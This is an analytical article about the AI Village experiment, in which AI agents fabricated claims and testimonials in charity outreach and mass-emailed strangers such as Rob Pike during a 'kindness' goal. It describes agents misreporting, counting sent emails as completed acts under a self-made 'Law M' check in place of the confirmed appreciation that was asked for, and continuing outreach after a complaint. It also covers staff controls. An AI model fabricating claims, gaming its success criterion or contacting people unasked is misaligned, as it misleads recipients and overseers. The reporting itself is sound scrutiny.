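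That is about one summary in 1,700, but this figure doesn't measure how often the agents deceive people. Much of their reasoning is about which button to click, where there is nothing to lie about. A summary can also leave out an intention that was in the full reasoning, and a model can write a false sentence without first stating an intention to. The review found openly planned fabrication, but rarely. It doesn't explain the emails to charities, because Tekofsky had found no stated intention to lie or exaggerate in the Claudes' reasoning about them.

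The main innocent explanation is that Haiku 4.5 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet inherited the error. They had not received Heifer's replies, so they relied on what Sonnet 4.5 had told them and later on their own notes. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* describes something similar in ordinary AI work. When one AI cuts corners and writes a misleading account of the result, another AI that continues the project often fails to flag the problem, probably in part because the account has convinced it. But the essay suggests that the second AI is also misaligned, meaning that it is not really trying to do what its users want.

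Inherited error explains why the agents believed Heifer had looked at the screener. It doesn't explain the claims of adoption, global deployment and addiction programmes, which nobody had reported to the agents and which they added while writing. Nor does it explain the game emails, where there was no earlier mistake to repeat.

Another possibility is that the agents were guessing. Astral Codex Ten's *Shameless Guesses, Not Hallucinations* argues that a model that makes up an answer is giving its best guess and knows it is probably wrong, like a student who guesses on an exam rather than leave a blank. This explains the invented addresses well, since a charity usually has an email address, "info@" followed by its name is a reasonable guess, and the agent loses little if the message bounces. It is a poor explanation for the testimonials, because there was no real teacher whose words the agent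 was trying to guess, so the quotation could only mislead.

The examples Tekofsky published all make the product or the sender look better, which also counts against simple confusion. An agent that had lost track of the facts should sometimes have undersold its product, by forgetting a feature or reporting too few users. Tekofsky chose the examples partly because they were funny, so they are a biased sample, but she also describes a general pattern of "self-serving falsehoods" across the Village.

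This tendency also appears in models other than Claude and outside the Village's memory system. *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (2025) tested 11 agents on deliberately sabotaged tasks, for instance by breaking a tool or asking for a file that the agent could not download. All 11 showed what the paper calls upward deception: they guessed, simulated a result or switched to another source, then gave a confident answer without mentioning the problem. Several fabricated a file. One of the 11 was Gemini 2.5 Pro, the Village's most honest correspondent. These agents were misreporting to the user who had set the task, whereas the Village's Claudes were misleading outsiders on behalf of a goal. But in both cases, agents lacked something they needed to succeed and wrote as though they had it. The Claudes lacked satisfied users, and the people they emailed had no easy way to know that.

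## The week of kindness and the email to Rob Pike

On Monday, 22 December 2025, Binksmith asked the ten agents to spend the week on "as many (and as wonderful!) acts of kindness" as they could manage together. In his message, which opens AI Digest's *Do random acts of kindness!* (2025), he said he wanted them to be kind to a variety of humans, and that an act would count only if they got confirmation that the person appreciated it. He also advised them to try many different things in parallel rather than cluster on one.

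Christmas Day was the fourth of the goal's five days. Claude Opus 4.5 had sent its first thank-you email to a stranger 82 minutes after Binksmith's message. Later coverage often treats the goal as lasting a single day, and Gizmodo calls it December 25's goal.

The instruction did not mention email. Tekofsky recalls that the agents also answered requests from viewers and provided technical support. But an agent can only give that kind of help when someone asks for it. It can write to strangers at any time, and Binksmith had asked for as many acts as possible.

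### Proof of sending instead of thanks

The agents divided up the work within minutes. Claude Haiku 4.5 would thank people in the AI community, Opus 4.5 would email open-source maintainers, and Gemini 3 Pro would fix bugs in GitHub projects. One agent announced that it had completed a first phase by appreciating "All 9 Teammates", meaning the other agents, although Binksmith had asked for humans.

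To decide when an email was finished, the agents used a procedure they called "Law M". An agent following it checked four things:

- It had clicked Send.
- Gmail had displayed its brief "Message sent" notice.
- The number of messages in the Sent folder had gone up by one.
- The new email was at the top of that folder, with the right time.

The procedure addressed a real weakness. According to AI Digest's profile, Opus 4.5 often types an email and never clicks Send, or ends its session before taking the screenshot that would show whether the email went out. It needed thirteen sessions to send one email to Rasmus Lerdorf, who created the programming language PHP. Checking the Sent folder would also have shown that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had not sent outreach emails it claimed to have sent during the merchandise contest.

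But the Sent folder can't show whether anyone read or liked a message. It also can't show that the address exists, because failure notices arrive later, in the inbox. The agents still recorded emails that passed the check as completed acts of kindness.

By Christmas Day the agents had counted 157 acts of kindness. The only confirmed positive response that AI Digest mentions came from Laurie Blake of Caning Canada, a chair-caning business. DeepSeek-V3.2 had also received two replies by 23 December. Binksmith pointed out that something the agent had shared would open only on the agent's own computer, and Isaac Druin sent detailed feedback. Even if both of them were grateful, that makes only three acts that met Binksmith's condition.

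Forgetting probably does not explain why the agents dropped the condition. Binksmith explains that the staff put a reminder of the current goal in each agent's prompt to help it remember the specifics. If that week's reminder contained the full instruction, the agents had it in their prompts every time they wrote. But it may have contained only the title, in which case they had to rely on their memories and the chat.

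A better explanation is that an agent can confirm that it sent a message much sooner than it can confirm that the recipient appreciated it. A stranger may take days to answer, especially over Christmas, and most never will. Gmail shows within seconds that a message was sent, while the agent is still in the same session and can record the result in its notes.

### Who wrote to whom, and how often

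The counts below come from AI Digest's goal summary, except for Opus's three emails on Christmas Day, which appear in a log that Willison published. Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of the ten agents, wrote the summary.

| Date | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Sonnet | Total "acts" so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 December | 24 | 11 | No figure | No figure |
| 23 December | 31 | 12 | 14 | No figure |
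| 24 December | No figure | No figure | No figure | 118 |
| 25 December | No figure | At least 3 | No figure | 157 |

Sonnet 3.7 and Sonnet 4.5 were both in the Village that week, and it is unclear which one sent the 14 emails. Haiku's 31 emails could be its count for the second day alone or its total for the first two days.

It is also unclear who performed the 157 acts. The figure directly follows a sentence about Haiku's emails, which suggests that it is Haiku's own total, but it could equally be the group's. AI Digest's profile of the agent, *Claude Haiku 4.5*, credits it with "over a hundred appreciation emails" that week, which fits either reading.

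If the 157 emails came from the whole group, Haiku sent more than 100 of them, leaving at most 56 for the other nine agents. Opus and Sonnet sent 40 of those, and GPT-5.2 sent at least one, to the teaching organisation The Carpentries. The remaining 15 at most would have to include Opus's emails from Christmas Eve and the rest of Christmas Day, plus everything else the other agents sent, which is possible but tight. If Haiku sent all 157, the same 41 emails from the other agents bring the total to at least 198.

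The summary opens by claiming that the agents sent "hundreds" of emails, which fits the second reading but is an exaggeration on the first. The tally may also include acts that were not emails to strangers, such as thanking the nine teammates. Counting the messages in each agent's Sent folder, using the screenshots in AI Digest's dataset, would settle the question. Until someone does, the total could be anywhere from about 150 to well over 200.

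Opus's Sent folder held 59 messages just after the email to Pike. That number includes any it had sent for earlier goals since joining the Village on 25 November, and excludes any it sent later that week.

The agents wrote to a wider range of people than the publicity about Pike suggests. Sonnet wrote to craft bloggers. Haiku emailed Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, and the investor Paul Graham on Christmas Eve, then the AI researchers Yann LeCun, Fei-Fei Li and Geoffrey Hinton on Christmas Day. The Hacker News user da_grift_shift looked through that day's activity and listed educators, computer scientists, after-school programmes and charities as recipients.

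It's FOSS's *Co-Creator of Go Language is Rightly Furious Over This Appreciation Email* quotes an earlier version of the goal summary, in which the agents sent hundreds of emails "to famous programmers". The current version has "developers and educators", which is closer to the range of people the agents wrote to but still leaves out the craft bloggers.

### Famous programmers with public addresses

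Opus had sent its first email on 22 December to Denis Pushkarev, who maintains core-js, code that a great many websites use. By Christmas Day it had moved on to better-known programmers. It wrote first to Anders Hejlsberg, the designer of C#, then to Guido van Rossum, the creator of Python, and then to Rob Pike, who co-created Go.

Programmers were convenient recipients because Opus could find their real addresses. The version-control program Git stores the author's name and email address with each change to a project. On GitHub, which hosts many such projects, adding ".patch" to the web address of a change displays it as plain text, usually with the author's email address at the top. This works even if the author has hidden the address on their GitHub profile. Opus began using the technique on 24 December and found Pike's address the next day in a change to the Go project.

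Unlike the Claude agents in the autumn, which had invented most of their addresses, Opus looked up Pike's real one, and the email arrived.

Fame also made the emails easier to write, because a language model learns a lot about well-known people in training. When Opus reported finding Pike's address, it listed his main projects and one of his books in the same message, before it started writing the email. It probably needed little or no research for the text. A good letter to the maintainer of an obscure program would have taken more reading.

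The focus on celebrities led to the clustering that Binksmith had warned against. After Pike, Opus named Torvalds, JavaScript creator Brendan Eich and Unix co-creator Ken Thompson as possible next recipients. Haiku had written to both Torvalds and Eich the day before.

### Six minutes on Christmas morning

Willison published four progress messages that Opus wrote while preparing the email to Pike. The times are in UTC.

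| Time | What Opus had done | What it still had to do |
|---|---|---|
| 18:37:38 | Found the address and typed it into the To field | Write the subject and text |
| 18:39:29 | Typed the subject | Write the text |
| 18:42:26 | Typed the text | Check that the text had appeared, then send |
| 18:43:34 | Sent the email and completed the Law M check | Choose the next recipient |

Opus ended its computer session after each of the first three steps and had to start another to continue. It typed the text with xdotool, a program that imitates a keyboard, but stopped before taking a screenshot, so it did not know whether the text had appeared in Gmail. Its message then listed the state of each part of the email and the Sent folder count, 58. In the next session it clicked Send and saw the notice and the count rise to 59.

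The first and last messages were just under six minutes apart. Opus must have picked Pike shortly before the first of these, after emailing van Rossum at 18:28. It had emailed Hejlsberg at 18:14, so it was spending about 15 minutes on each recipient.

Opus could have reconsidered at each of the three interruptions. In its messages, it explained choosing Pike by calling him "a legendary figure" and otherwise covered what it still had to type, click or verify. The messages don't mention whether Pike would want the email or how Opus would find out if he appreciated it. However, they are progress reports, and Opus may have considered these questions in reasoning that Willison did not reproduce.

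The goal summary dates Opus's discovery of a complaint from the programmer Dan Abramov to 18:10 UTC on Christmas Day, but the entry probably belongs to 26 December. The same entry includes van Rossum's reply, "Stop", and Opus did not email van Rossum until 18:28 on Christmas Day. An agent's comment on the two complaints also refers to "Adam's new policy", and the summary places Binksmith's new rule on 26 December. The date matters because 18:10 was half an hour before the email to Pike. If that time were right, Opus would have carried on after someone had told it that its emails were spam.

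Hacker News user wrs reported that Opus was also preparing a similar email to William Kahan, a computer scientist known for his work on how computers handle decimal fractions. The three examples that da_grift_shift linked to are timestamped between 19:52 and 21:21 UTC, which suggests the agents were still emailing people more than two and a half hours after the message to Pike.

Opus recorded the time of the Pike email as 10:43 AM, but the screenshot Pike posted shows 5:43 AM. The times differ because Gmail displays them in the reader's own time zone. The agent's account used Pacific time, which is eight hours behind UTC in winter, so 10:43 AM there was 18:43 UTC. Pike's clock must have been eleven hours ahead of UTC, as clocks in Sydney are in December. The email, which began "On this Christmas Day", therefore reached him on the morning of 26 December.

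### What Pike received

Opus gave the email the subject "Thank You for Go, Plan 9, UTF-8, and Decades of Unix Innovation". The text is about 170 words long and opens with "deep gratitude" for his contributions to computing over more than four decades. It then goes through them:

- Go, the programming language, which Opus praises for its simplicity
- Plan 9, an operating system from Bell Labs
- UTF-8, the standard way of encoding text so that computers can handle most of the world's writing systems
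- The text editors sam and Acme
- Two programming books that he wrote with Brian Kernighan

Each item comes with a line of praise, and most of the material could have come from an encyclopedia entry. Opus doesn't mention writing a program in Go or learning anything from the books, but it writes as if it belonged to the community of programmers. It thanks Pike for what he had "given us" and for "showing us" that "the best solutions often come from removing complexity rather than adding ...". Pike picked up this theme of simplicity in his furious public response.

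The email was clearly labeled as coming from an AI. Gmail showed the sender as "Claude Opus 4.5 Model", with an address at agentvillage.org. The signature included the model's name, "AI Village" and a link to the project's website. Below it was a notice that Pike was interacting with an AI system, that its conversations were public by default, and that he should not share anything he wanted to keep private.

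In Pike's screenshot, the subject line also starts with "From AI, Public:", which is missing from the subject that Opus recorded. Opus did not mention typing the notice either. Google Workspace, which lets an administrator add text to outgoing messages automatically, most likely added both labels. If so, the staff had arranged for recipients to know that an AI was writing to them, regardless of what the agent wrote.

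The labels were less helpful in showing who was responsible, because they named the model and the project but not Sage or any of its staff. Willison saw several comments from people who were angry with Anthropic, which makes Claude but had no part in running the experiment. Pike could have followed the link to find out more, but the email itself did not name anyone he could complain to or offer a way to decline further messages.

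### A shorter note to The Carpentries

Willison also found an email that GPT-5.2 had sent to The Carpentries, a nonprofit that teaches researchers to program and work with data. The email's date is uncertain. The screenshot comes from the replay of Day 265, which would be 22 December by the count in Opus's log, but Willison presents the email as part of the Christmas Day activity.

The note is about 65 words long, well under half the length of the email to Pike. GPT-5.2 wrote to a team address and named the AI Village project in its first sentence, whereas Opus had named it only in the signature. GPT-5.2 thanked the organisation in general terms for its lessons and its community-driven approach to instructors, and did not add a moral. A reader would have known within a few seconds what the email was and who had sent it.

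Like Opus, GPT-5.2 described the recipient's work in terms that anyone could have taken from a website, and it didn't mention having used the lessons. It signed with its model name. The screenshot is from GPT-5.2's own mailbox and shows neither the "From AI" label nor the notice. If Workspace added those as the email went out, they would have appeared only in the copy The Carpentries received.

GPT-5.2 wrote "no reply needed" in the subject line and again at the end of the email. This was considerate, since it spared the nonprofit's staff from feeling they had to answer. But it also discouraged the reply that GPT-5.2 needed, because under Binksmith's rule the email could count only if someone confirmed that they appreciated it. Opus had not asked Pike for a reply either. Following the rule strictly would have created a different problem, because the agents would have had to ask strangers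 to confirm that they appreciated an unrequested email.

GPT-5.2's session was titled "Send Carpentries email (Law-M)", so a model from another company was using the check as well as the Claude agents. In the screenshot, the message has already gone out and GPT-5.2 is clicking a small arrow to confirm the full address it went to.

### What the staff approved

The staff set the goal, gave the agents their email accounts and very likely wrote the labels. There is no sign that anyone at Sage approved the choice of Pike, the use of an address from a code repository, the text of the email or the decision to send it. The agents did not need permission for any of this, since the approval tool came later. Binksmith writes that the staff introduced it because agents often overestimated their outreach's value to the recipient, or did not consider that value at all.

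The staff may have known that the agents were sending some emails. Binksmith had answered DeepSeek by 23 December, though he would not have learned from a message by one of his own agents how many strangers the others were writing to. The chat and the agents' screens were public, so anyone at Sage could have watched Opus on Christmas morning. AI Digest does not mention in its summary of the week that any staff member intervened before the email to Pike.

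Tekofsky writes that the spam happened "without human prompting". This is accurate for the agents' choice of email, recipients and wording, but less accurate for the volume. Binksmith had asked for as many acts of kindness as possible, for a variety of people, within a week, and his message set no limits on contacting strangers. The staff had known since November at the latest that agents with such a goal might send hundreds of emails.

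## How recipients and the public reacted

Apart from Binksmith, only five people are known to have responded to a kindness email, or about 3% of recipients even on the lowest estimate of how many there were. Isaac Druin and Laurie Blake replied kindly, Dan Abramov and Guido van Rossum complained to the agent, and Rob Pike complained in public.

### Replies to the agents

The agents interpreted the lack of replies optimistically, according to AI Digest. But some emails may have gone to spam, and many people delete unwanted email without replying. One Hacker News commenter who does this could not see why anyone had bothered to respond.

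The agents took Blake's warm reply as proof that they were on the right track. It shows at least that an unsolicited email from an agent could please someone, but it is unknown whether Blake noticed that an AI wrote it.

Heifer International had politely refused an offer in the autumn. The thank-you notes made no offer, so recipients who disliked them could only ignore them or complain. Van Rossum wrote only "Stop." Abramov asked Opus to tell "the entire village" that "spamming people is not actually a 'kindness'", and to confirm that it had raised the subject.

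Both quotations come from the goal summary, which shortens Abramov's message. In the suralind thread on Hacker News, the user neurostimulant independently described seeing Van Rossum's reply on the Village's website, and added that Opus then sent Van Rossum an apology instead of stopping.

Both private complaints arrived in Opus's inbox, and the email to Pike also came from Opus. Yet Opus had sent only 73 messages in total by the end of Christmas Day, while Claude Haiku 4.5 sent over a hundred appreciation emails that week. Opus may have drawn more complaints because it looked up programmers' working addresses, so more of its emails may have reached their intended recipients, but three complaints are too few to support a firmer conclusion.

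### Fourteen more emails after Pike's

Opus probably discovered the complaints on 26 December, although the goal summary dates this to Christmas Day. It is still unclear when van Rossum replied, and whether Opus saw his "Stop" while it was still writing to other people.

Neurostimulant's account fits two versions of events. The website replays past sessions, so the commenter may have watched a recording of Christmas Day, in which case Opus carried on contacting others after one recipient told it to stop. Or the commenter may have watched the live session on 26 December, when Opus opened the old conversation and apologised.

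Opus's end-of-day status, which another user copied into the suralind thread, is weak evidence that Opus did not send an apology on Christmas Day. It lists 17 acts for the day and a total of 73 sent messages. The email to Pike was the third act and brought the Sent folder to 59, so the 14 later acts account for all 14 later messages. However, Gmail normally groups a reply with the message it answers, so an apology might not have raised the count. The screenshots in AI Digest's dataset could show whether Opus sent one.

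Pike's anger came too late to affect any of those 14 emails. His screenshot, which Willison reproduced, shows the message as four hours old, so he took the screenshot no earlier than about 22:43 UTC, after Opus had finished for the day at 22:00.

The reported email to William Kahan is less certain. According to Slashdot's *Rob Pike Angered by 'AI Slop' Spam Sent By Agent Experiment*, one of Pike's followers said the same agent later wrote to Kahan, then 92. A Hacker News user also saw Opus preparing the message, so Opus probably sent it. It is unknown whether Kahan read it or how he reacted.

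### Pike's objection

Pike posted his response on the social network Bluesky, where it received 6,900 likes and 1,800 reposts, according to Slashdot. Most of it was about the AI industry. He accused "you people" of ravaging the planet, spending trillions on toxic equipment that nobody can recycle, and "blowing up society". He then turned to the email, complaining that they had still taken the time to have their "vile machines" thank him for "striving for simpler software". He said he could not remember when he had last been so angry.

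In a further comment, he complained that the industry had trained its models on data he had helped to produce, "without attribution or compensation". This makes the thank-you note more unpleasant, because the work Opus praised from memory, or writing about it, was probably in its training data. Pike also apologised for his own part in these developments, as a Hacker News commenter pointed out to people who had missed it.

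Readers disagreed about whether the email itself mattered to Pike. A commenter in the suralind thread thought he was upset about AI in general, while one on Slashdot insisted that he was "definitely" angry about the spam. His words support both views, since the email provoked him but he also complained about energy, hardware and training data, which a better email would not have resolved.

Pike's later conduct also suggests a broad objection. In February 2026, when the Go project's developers were discussing what to do with AI-generated code changes, he called accepting them "a very slippery slope" and recommended "simply saying, no" (golang-dev, *What should we do with CLs generated by AI?*, 2026). Those changes come from people who want to contribute to a project that accepts contributions, so unsolicited email was not the issue.

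Rich Hickey, the creator of the programming language Clojure, published a similar protest about an AI-generated message he received. Some readers assumed that this message also came from the Village, but the link is unconfirmed because, as a commenter on Hacker News noted, Hickey had hidden the sender and the content.

Pike's critics called him a hypocrite because he had worked for Google for many years while it built data centres and sold advertising. His defenders on Hacker News said that data centres' electricity use had been fairly flat until the AI boom. Another commenter replied that the chart offered as evidence showed use more than doubling between 2014 and 2022. Neither his work at Google nor data centres' electricity use affects whether he should have received the email.

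In Language Log's *From Mark V. Shaney to AI Village, and beyond* (2026), the linguist Mark Liberman sympathises with Pike but recalls Mark V. Shaney, a program that Pike helped develop more than four decades ago. It posted to a Usenet discussion group for single people, choosing each word at random from those that had followed the previous two words in earlier posts. Many readers thought a real person was writing.

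Opus was more honest than Shaney, since its email was clearly labeled. But Shaney posted in a public forum, where readers could skip its posts, while Opus emailed people directly. One commenter on frontpage, a site that copies Hacker News discussions, claimed that Shaney had wasted far more people's time, which may be true, but the commenter gave no figures.

### Blaming Anthropic

Some readers saw "Claude" in the sender's name and concluded that Anthropic had sent the email. Willison called the name a bad design choice for this reason.

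Some commenters were confused about who was responsible for the emails. In the suralind thread, one person mocked "some AI company" for instructing its own technology to do good, and another user replied that the organisation was a small charity. Someone else knew that Anthropic wasn't the sender but asked why it allowed such use. A third suggested that Anthropic forbid customers from using its trademark this way. On Slashdot, readers denounced "AI oligarchs", and somebody asked which oligarchs were supposed to be running Sage.

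One reply was that the email did come from Claude, though not from Anthropic. That is a fair description of who wrote the text, but a recipient who wants to complain needs to know who is responsible, and a model's name points to the company that makes it. Identifying the sender as "AI Village, a project of Sage" would have been just as honest and much more useful.

It is unclear whether Pike himself made this mistake. His "you people" can't have meant Sage alone, because he accused them of spending trillions on equipment and Sage is a charity with three staff. He may have thought a large AI company had written to him, or he may have known otherwise and been addressing the whole industry.

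### Who sent the email

Some critics thought that blaming Claude let the staff off too lightly. A commenter on frontpage argued that Binksmith, Miller and Tekofsky had sent the email themselves, using the AI as a tool. The commenter reasoned that somebody has to accept an email provider's terms and pay for the account, and that this person can't disclaim responsibility for what it sends.

Others answered that the AI had clearly sent it, because the instructions were broad and nobody had told Opus to email Pike. Both descriptions can be true. Opus's log shows that it chose the recipient and wrote the text, and Sage is responsible for setting it to work. One Hacker News participant said the question was who was responsible, not who wrote the words.

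People also disagreed about whether the lack of human involvement made the email more or less excusable. In the suralind thread, habryka argued that it made the email more excusable, because nobody was using the agents for personal gain and the email was a side effect of letting "weird alien children" set up their own society. Another user called it "the really insulting part" because no person had thought of thanking Pike.

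### Willison's criticism and Binksmith's answer

Willison found the experiment interesting as a test of what agents can do, but he objected to its wasting the time of people who had nothing to do with it. He thought the staff's November post about the charity emails missed the point by dwelling on the false claims. He wrote that agents will obviously make mistakes, and that the real problem was letting them write to strangers without human review. Deciding to take up a stranger's time, he argued, should remain "a uniquely human decision".

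The Pike email supports him on the first point. Pike was furious even though he didn't accuse Opus of getting anything wrong, so fixing the autumn's fabrications would not have prevented his reaction.

It is uncertain whether human review would have prevented the negative reaction, which Binksmith admitted was stronger than the staff would have predicted. A staff member reading the draft on Christmas morning would have seen a polite, labelled note to a famous programmer, and might well have approved it. Review would still have reduced the number of emails, because nobody at Sage would have wanted to read well over a hundred near-identical thank-you notes, and it would have made a person responsible for each one sent.

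Binksmith replied to Willison on Twitter. He said the staff want to know how well agents perform real-world tasks, such as running a shop or organising an event, which requires the agents to have their own accounts. He expected that the emails had wasted very little time. He said the staff had not "really grappled" with the question before because the agents had not emailed many people until recently. In retrospect, he thought the staff should probably have acted when the agents began writing to charities.

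The critics objected to agents writing to strangers without permission, which the need for an email account doesn't justify. An agent does need an account to open a shop, because the sites it uses require an email address. But staff could have allowed accounts while restricting unsolicited email, as they later did.

His estimate of the lost time also holds up. At an ordinary reading speed, the 170-word email to Pike takes about 45 seconds to read, so two hundred emails of that length would take recipients two and a half hours in total. Opus had spent about 15 minutes on each recipient that morning, many times longer than an email takes to read.

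Many commenters, though, were bothered that none of that quarter of an hour was a person's time. Hijodelsol, in the suralind thread, argued that delegating a thank-you note to a machine while expecting a human to read it ranks the sender's time above the recipient's. The burden on recipients might also stop being trivial if thousands of operators reason the same way as this one experiment. By May 2026, Sloan (2026), in *Laying it on thick*, had noticed a sharp increase in emails that an AI had apparently customised for hundreds of recipients.

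Binksmith's claim that the question was new is the weakest part of his defence, and he partly withdrew it. The staff had published a post about some 300 attempted emails five weeks earlier. The public's dislike of AI fan mail was also already known. Willison pointed to the backlash against a Google advertisement in which the company's Gemini model helps a child write to a hero.

Binksmith also maintained that watching agents pursue open-ended goals is generally valuable. Hawking, in *Legendary Dev Loses His Mind Over AI Agent’s Unsolicited ‘Act of Kindness’*, was unimpressed and contrasted the $1,984 the agents had raised for charity with the enormous cost of building and running such models. The Village is an inefficient way to raise money, since by June 2026 a month of its computing cost about five times that sum. But the fundraiser was one goal among many, and the staff had set it to see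 what the agents would do. A fairer question is whether the staff needed to let the agents email strangers to find out. By Christmas, they had already learned from the autumn campaigns that agents under pressure to produce results send a lot of email.

### Was the anger disproportionate?

Some commenters thought the affair was silly. One in the suralind thread argued that the email caused "zero harm" and was not as bad as normal spam. A university employee on Slashdot described getting at least 50 invitations to obscure conferences and fake journals, none with a notice that an AI was involved. By comparison, Opus identified itself to Pike, asked him for nothing and sold nothing.

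On frontpage, the user dwohnitmok made the most careful case against publicly naming every employee. It accepted the critics' claim that the staff had sent the emails, which would mean that three people had sent 157 bland thank-you notes that asked for nothing. dwohnitmok considered that wasteful and annoying, but doubted that it justified the naming, which Hacker News rarely does even to companies that behave worse, and thought a warning to Sage would have been enough.

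This argument is persuasive about the naming of staff but less so about Pike, whose post named no one at Sage. Much of the anger at the charity came from other people, and some of it probably came from feelings about AI companies that had little to do with three people at a nonprofit.

Publishing recipients' replies did some harm. Abramov sent his complaint to an agent's inbox, and AI Digest's summary now quotes it under his name on a public page. The notice at the foot of the email had said this could happen, though he may not have read it. He hadn't asked to join the conversation, and replying to object meant adding to the published record.

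Replying to benatkin, who had called the email "nice enough", the user dragonwriter argued that legitimate research would not affect people without their consent. Others scoffed that they got more meaningless emails from their relatives. da_grift_shift compared the Village to University of Minnesota researchers who had experimented on the Linux developers' mailing list by deliberately introducing bugs. The comparison is unfair in one respect, since those researchers relied on deception and the Village's emails were labelled. But in both cases, people became subjects of an experiment without agreeing to it.

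Dragonwriter also objected to how Opus had found addresses, calling it deanonymisation. That overstates what happened to Pike, because Opus used an address at golang.org, the domain from which he posts to the project's public mailing list. GitHub also offers a substitute address to users who want to keep theirs private. The objection is stronger for a programmer who had hidden the address on their profile and didn't know about the ".patch" page. Finding an address also doesn't in itself give the sender a reason to use it.

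### AI authorship, consent and volume

People who disliked the emails had at least three reasons: an AI had written them, nobody had asked for them, and there were too many. It matters which reason was strongest, because each calls for a different remedy.

The most common complaint in the public discussion was that an AI had written the email. suralind compared it to a monthly pay rise of 2 złoty, about 50 cents, that some workers at a relative's company had received, which was so small that it felt like a slap in the face. On Hacker News, one commenter doubted that a thank-you from a language model could have any value, however specific or accurate, and asked what sense it makes "to have your calculator send you a Christmas card". On this view, gratitude is worth something because a person felt it, and since no person felt the gratitude in Opus's email, neither review nor better wording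 would help.

The direct complaints fit this explanation less well. Abramov complained of "spamming", which refers to unsolicited bulk messages, regardless of who wrote them. Van Rossum gave no reason. Only Pike focused on the machines, and he had much larger grievances against them than unsolicited email.

The number of emails probably had little effect on how recipients reacted, because each of them saw only one. It mattered more to people who looked at the project afterwards and found the rest. Andrew Bonar, in emailexpert's *When AI Kindness Feels Like Spam*, considers the kindness emails a textbook case of spam by the email industry's standards. Spamhaus, which publishes widely used lists of spam sources, defines spam as unsolicited bulk email. The emails were certainly unsolicited, but "bulk" is more debatable. Bonar takes it to mean substantially similar content at scale, and Opus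 wrote 17 separate texts on its busiest known day, which a person could do in an afternoon.

He also applied guidance from M3AAWG, an industry group that fights email abuse. The guidance focuses on deceptive practices, and under it he counted the "Law M" check as simulated engagement. This seems wrong, because the check only had an agent look at its own screen and Sent folder. It produced no fake opens or replies that could have misled an email provider.

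Later emails from agents offer a rough comparison. *I Posted on Hacker News. Two AI Agents Emailed Me* describes two emails that the developer JayJay received after mentioning a software product online. One offered competitor research and the other criticised the product's pricing. Both agents identified themselves as AI. JayJay approved of this ("No pretending") and thought the first agent had done its research.

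The security expert Bruce Schneier got two emails, one from an agent that introduced itself as an autonomous Claude instance with 24 hours to turn $4.75 into $10. In *AI Agents Are Now Emailing Me with Their Security Concerns*, Schneier (2026) called the emails "vaguely coherent" and joked that plenty of humans also write to him with random security problems.

Neither man had asked for these AI-written emails, yet they were amused or even interested. So unsolicited email from an AI doesn't always make people angry. It may have helped that the agents that wrote to JayJay offered something besides praise. The two men may also be more patient than Pike, or less opposed to AI, and such emails were less of a surprise by 2026.

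The investor Paul Graham, to whom Haiku had written on Christmas Eve, raised a different objection in May 2026, when he complained about founders who sign their names to emails that an AI wrote. Willison (2026) quoted him as saying this "feels like being lied to". Pike, by contrast, knew from the start that Opus's thank-you email came from a machine, and that was part of what made him angry.

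## The limits placed on outreach and what the agents did next

The staff first restricted the agents' outreach on 26 December 2025, the day after the email to Pike. In his reply to Willison, Binksmith said they had added an instruction against unsolicited email to the agents' prompts for that day's run and had also messaged it to the agents. According to AI Digest, the agents could no longer email anyone who had not contacted them first.

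The agents stopped sending the emails at once. AI Digest presents this as a response to the complaints from Abramov and van Rossum, but the new policy already existed when the agents discussed those complaints. Nobody knows whether the complaints alone would have stopped the emails.

### From email to GitHub in 37 minutes

The agents still had a goal to pursue, so they began preparing contributions to open-source projects. Thirty-seven minutes after announcing the first rule, Binksmith also ruled out GitHub comments and pull requests. A pull request is a proposed change to someone else's code, which a maintainer has to read, test, and accept or reject. That can take far longer than reading a thank-you note, so pull requests might have been a bigger burden on the same people than the emails.

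Willison at first thought that an instruction was a poor solution, since the staff could have disabled the agents' Workspace accounts. He changed his mind because each agent can freely use a computer with a browser, so an agent without a Gmail account could register for free webmail elsewhere. If the staff had closed the accounts, the agents would also have lost their sign-ins on other websites, and they could still have commented on GitHub.

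An instruction can cover all of these routes, but it works only if the agents follow it. The staff put this one in the prompt as well as the chat, which helped because agents can forget chat messages.

### Kindness on request

The agents spent much of the remaining day writing "Pull-Based, Consent-Centric Kindness: A Field Guide for AI Village", which had appendices and a decision tree. Its main idea was that agents should help people who ask for it. GPT-5.1 put the case against the emails this way: "Kindness without the option to say 'no thanks' is just pressure with a smile."

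Atlas Goldberg, who had contacted Claude Opus 4.5 for an interview, suggested a website where people could request help. The agents built a working form with consent checkboxes and a limit on how often anyone could submit it. At 12:59 pm, about an hour before the Village's usual closing time, they asked Binksmith to approve it. They kept checking Gmail for his answer but didn't receive one. They left handover notes for Day 270, but by their own count that was a Saturday, when the Village doesn't run, and the kindness goal had ended.

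The form suited Binksmith's original condition better than the emails had, because someone who asks for help will probably say whether it was useful. But people would have had to find out about the form, and the agents could no longer write to strangers to tell them.

### How the approval tool works

The staff replaced the outright ban with a way to ask for permission on 14 April 2026, by the Village's day count. AI Digest's *Choose a charity and raise as much money as you can* (2026) gives the tool's full name as "request_approval_for_unsolicited_outreach". According to Binksmith, it works like this:

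1. The agent submits the name of the recipient and the content of the message.
2. The staff judge whether the message would provide "substantial value" to the person receiving it.
3. They approve or deny the request. After a denial, a prompt tells the agent not to go ahead.

Agents have to use the tool before contacting real people or posting on websites meant for humans. This requirement is broader than the December rules, which named email and GitHub. Agents don't need the tool to reply to people who wrote to them first or to contact AIs outside the Village.

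The email to Pike would probably fail the staff's test, because it offered him only praise. The pitch for the benefits screener might have passed if the staff thought a charity could use the screener. Fundraising is harder to justify under the test. An appeal may do a lot of good for a charity's patients, but it asks the recipient for money, and only benefits to the recipient count.

The tool also relies on the agents' cooperation. Binksmith describes nothing that would prevent an agent from opening Gmail after a denial or sending a different text from the one it submitted. He gives no approval rate and reports no breaches. Researchers with access to the project's dataset could compare the requests with the messages the agents sent.

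Three weeks after the tool appeared, Willison criticised a different project, whose agent had sent suppliers emails headed "EMERGENCY" to correct its own orders. He thought this was worse than an unwanted thank-you note, and asked that experiments like it keep human operators "in-the-loop for outbound actions that affect other people". The Village's tool meets that request when an agent first contacts someone, but not for anything the agent writes after that person replies.

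### A second fundraiser

The tool arrived during a fundraiser. On 2 April, the Village's first anniversary, Binksmith had asked the most capable agents to repeat the 2025 goal, and they chose Doctors Without Borders (MSF).

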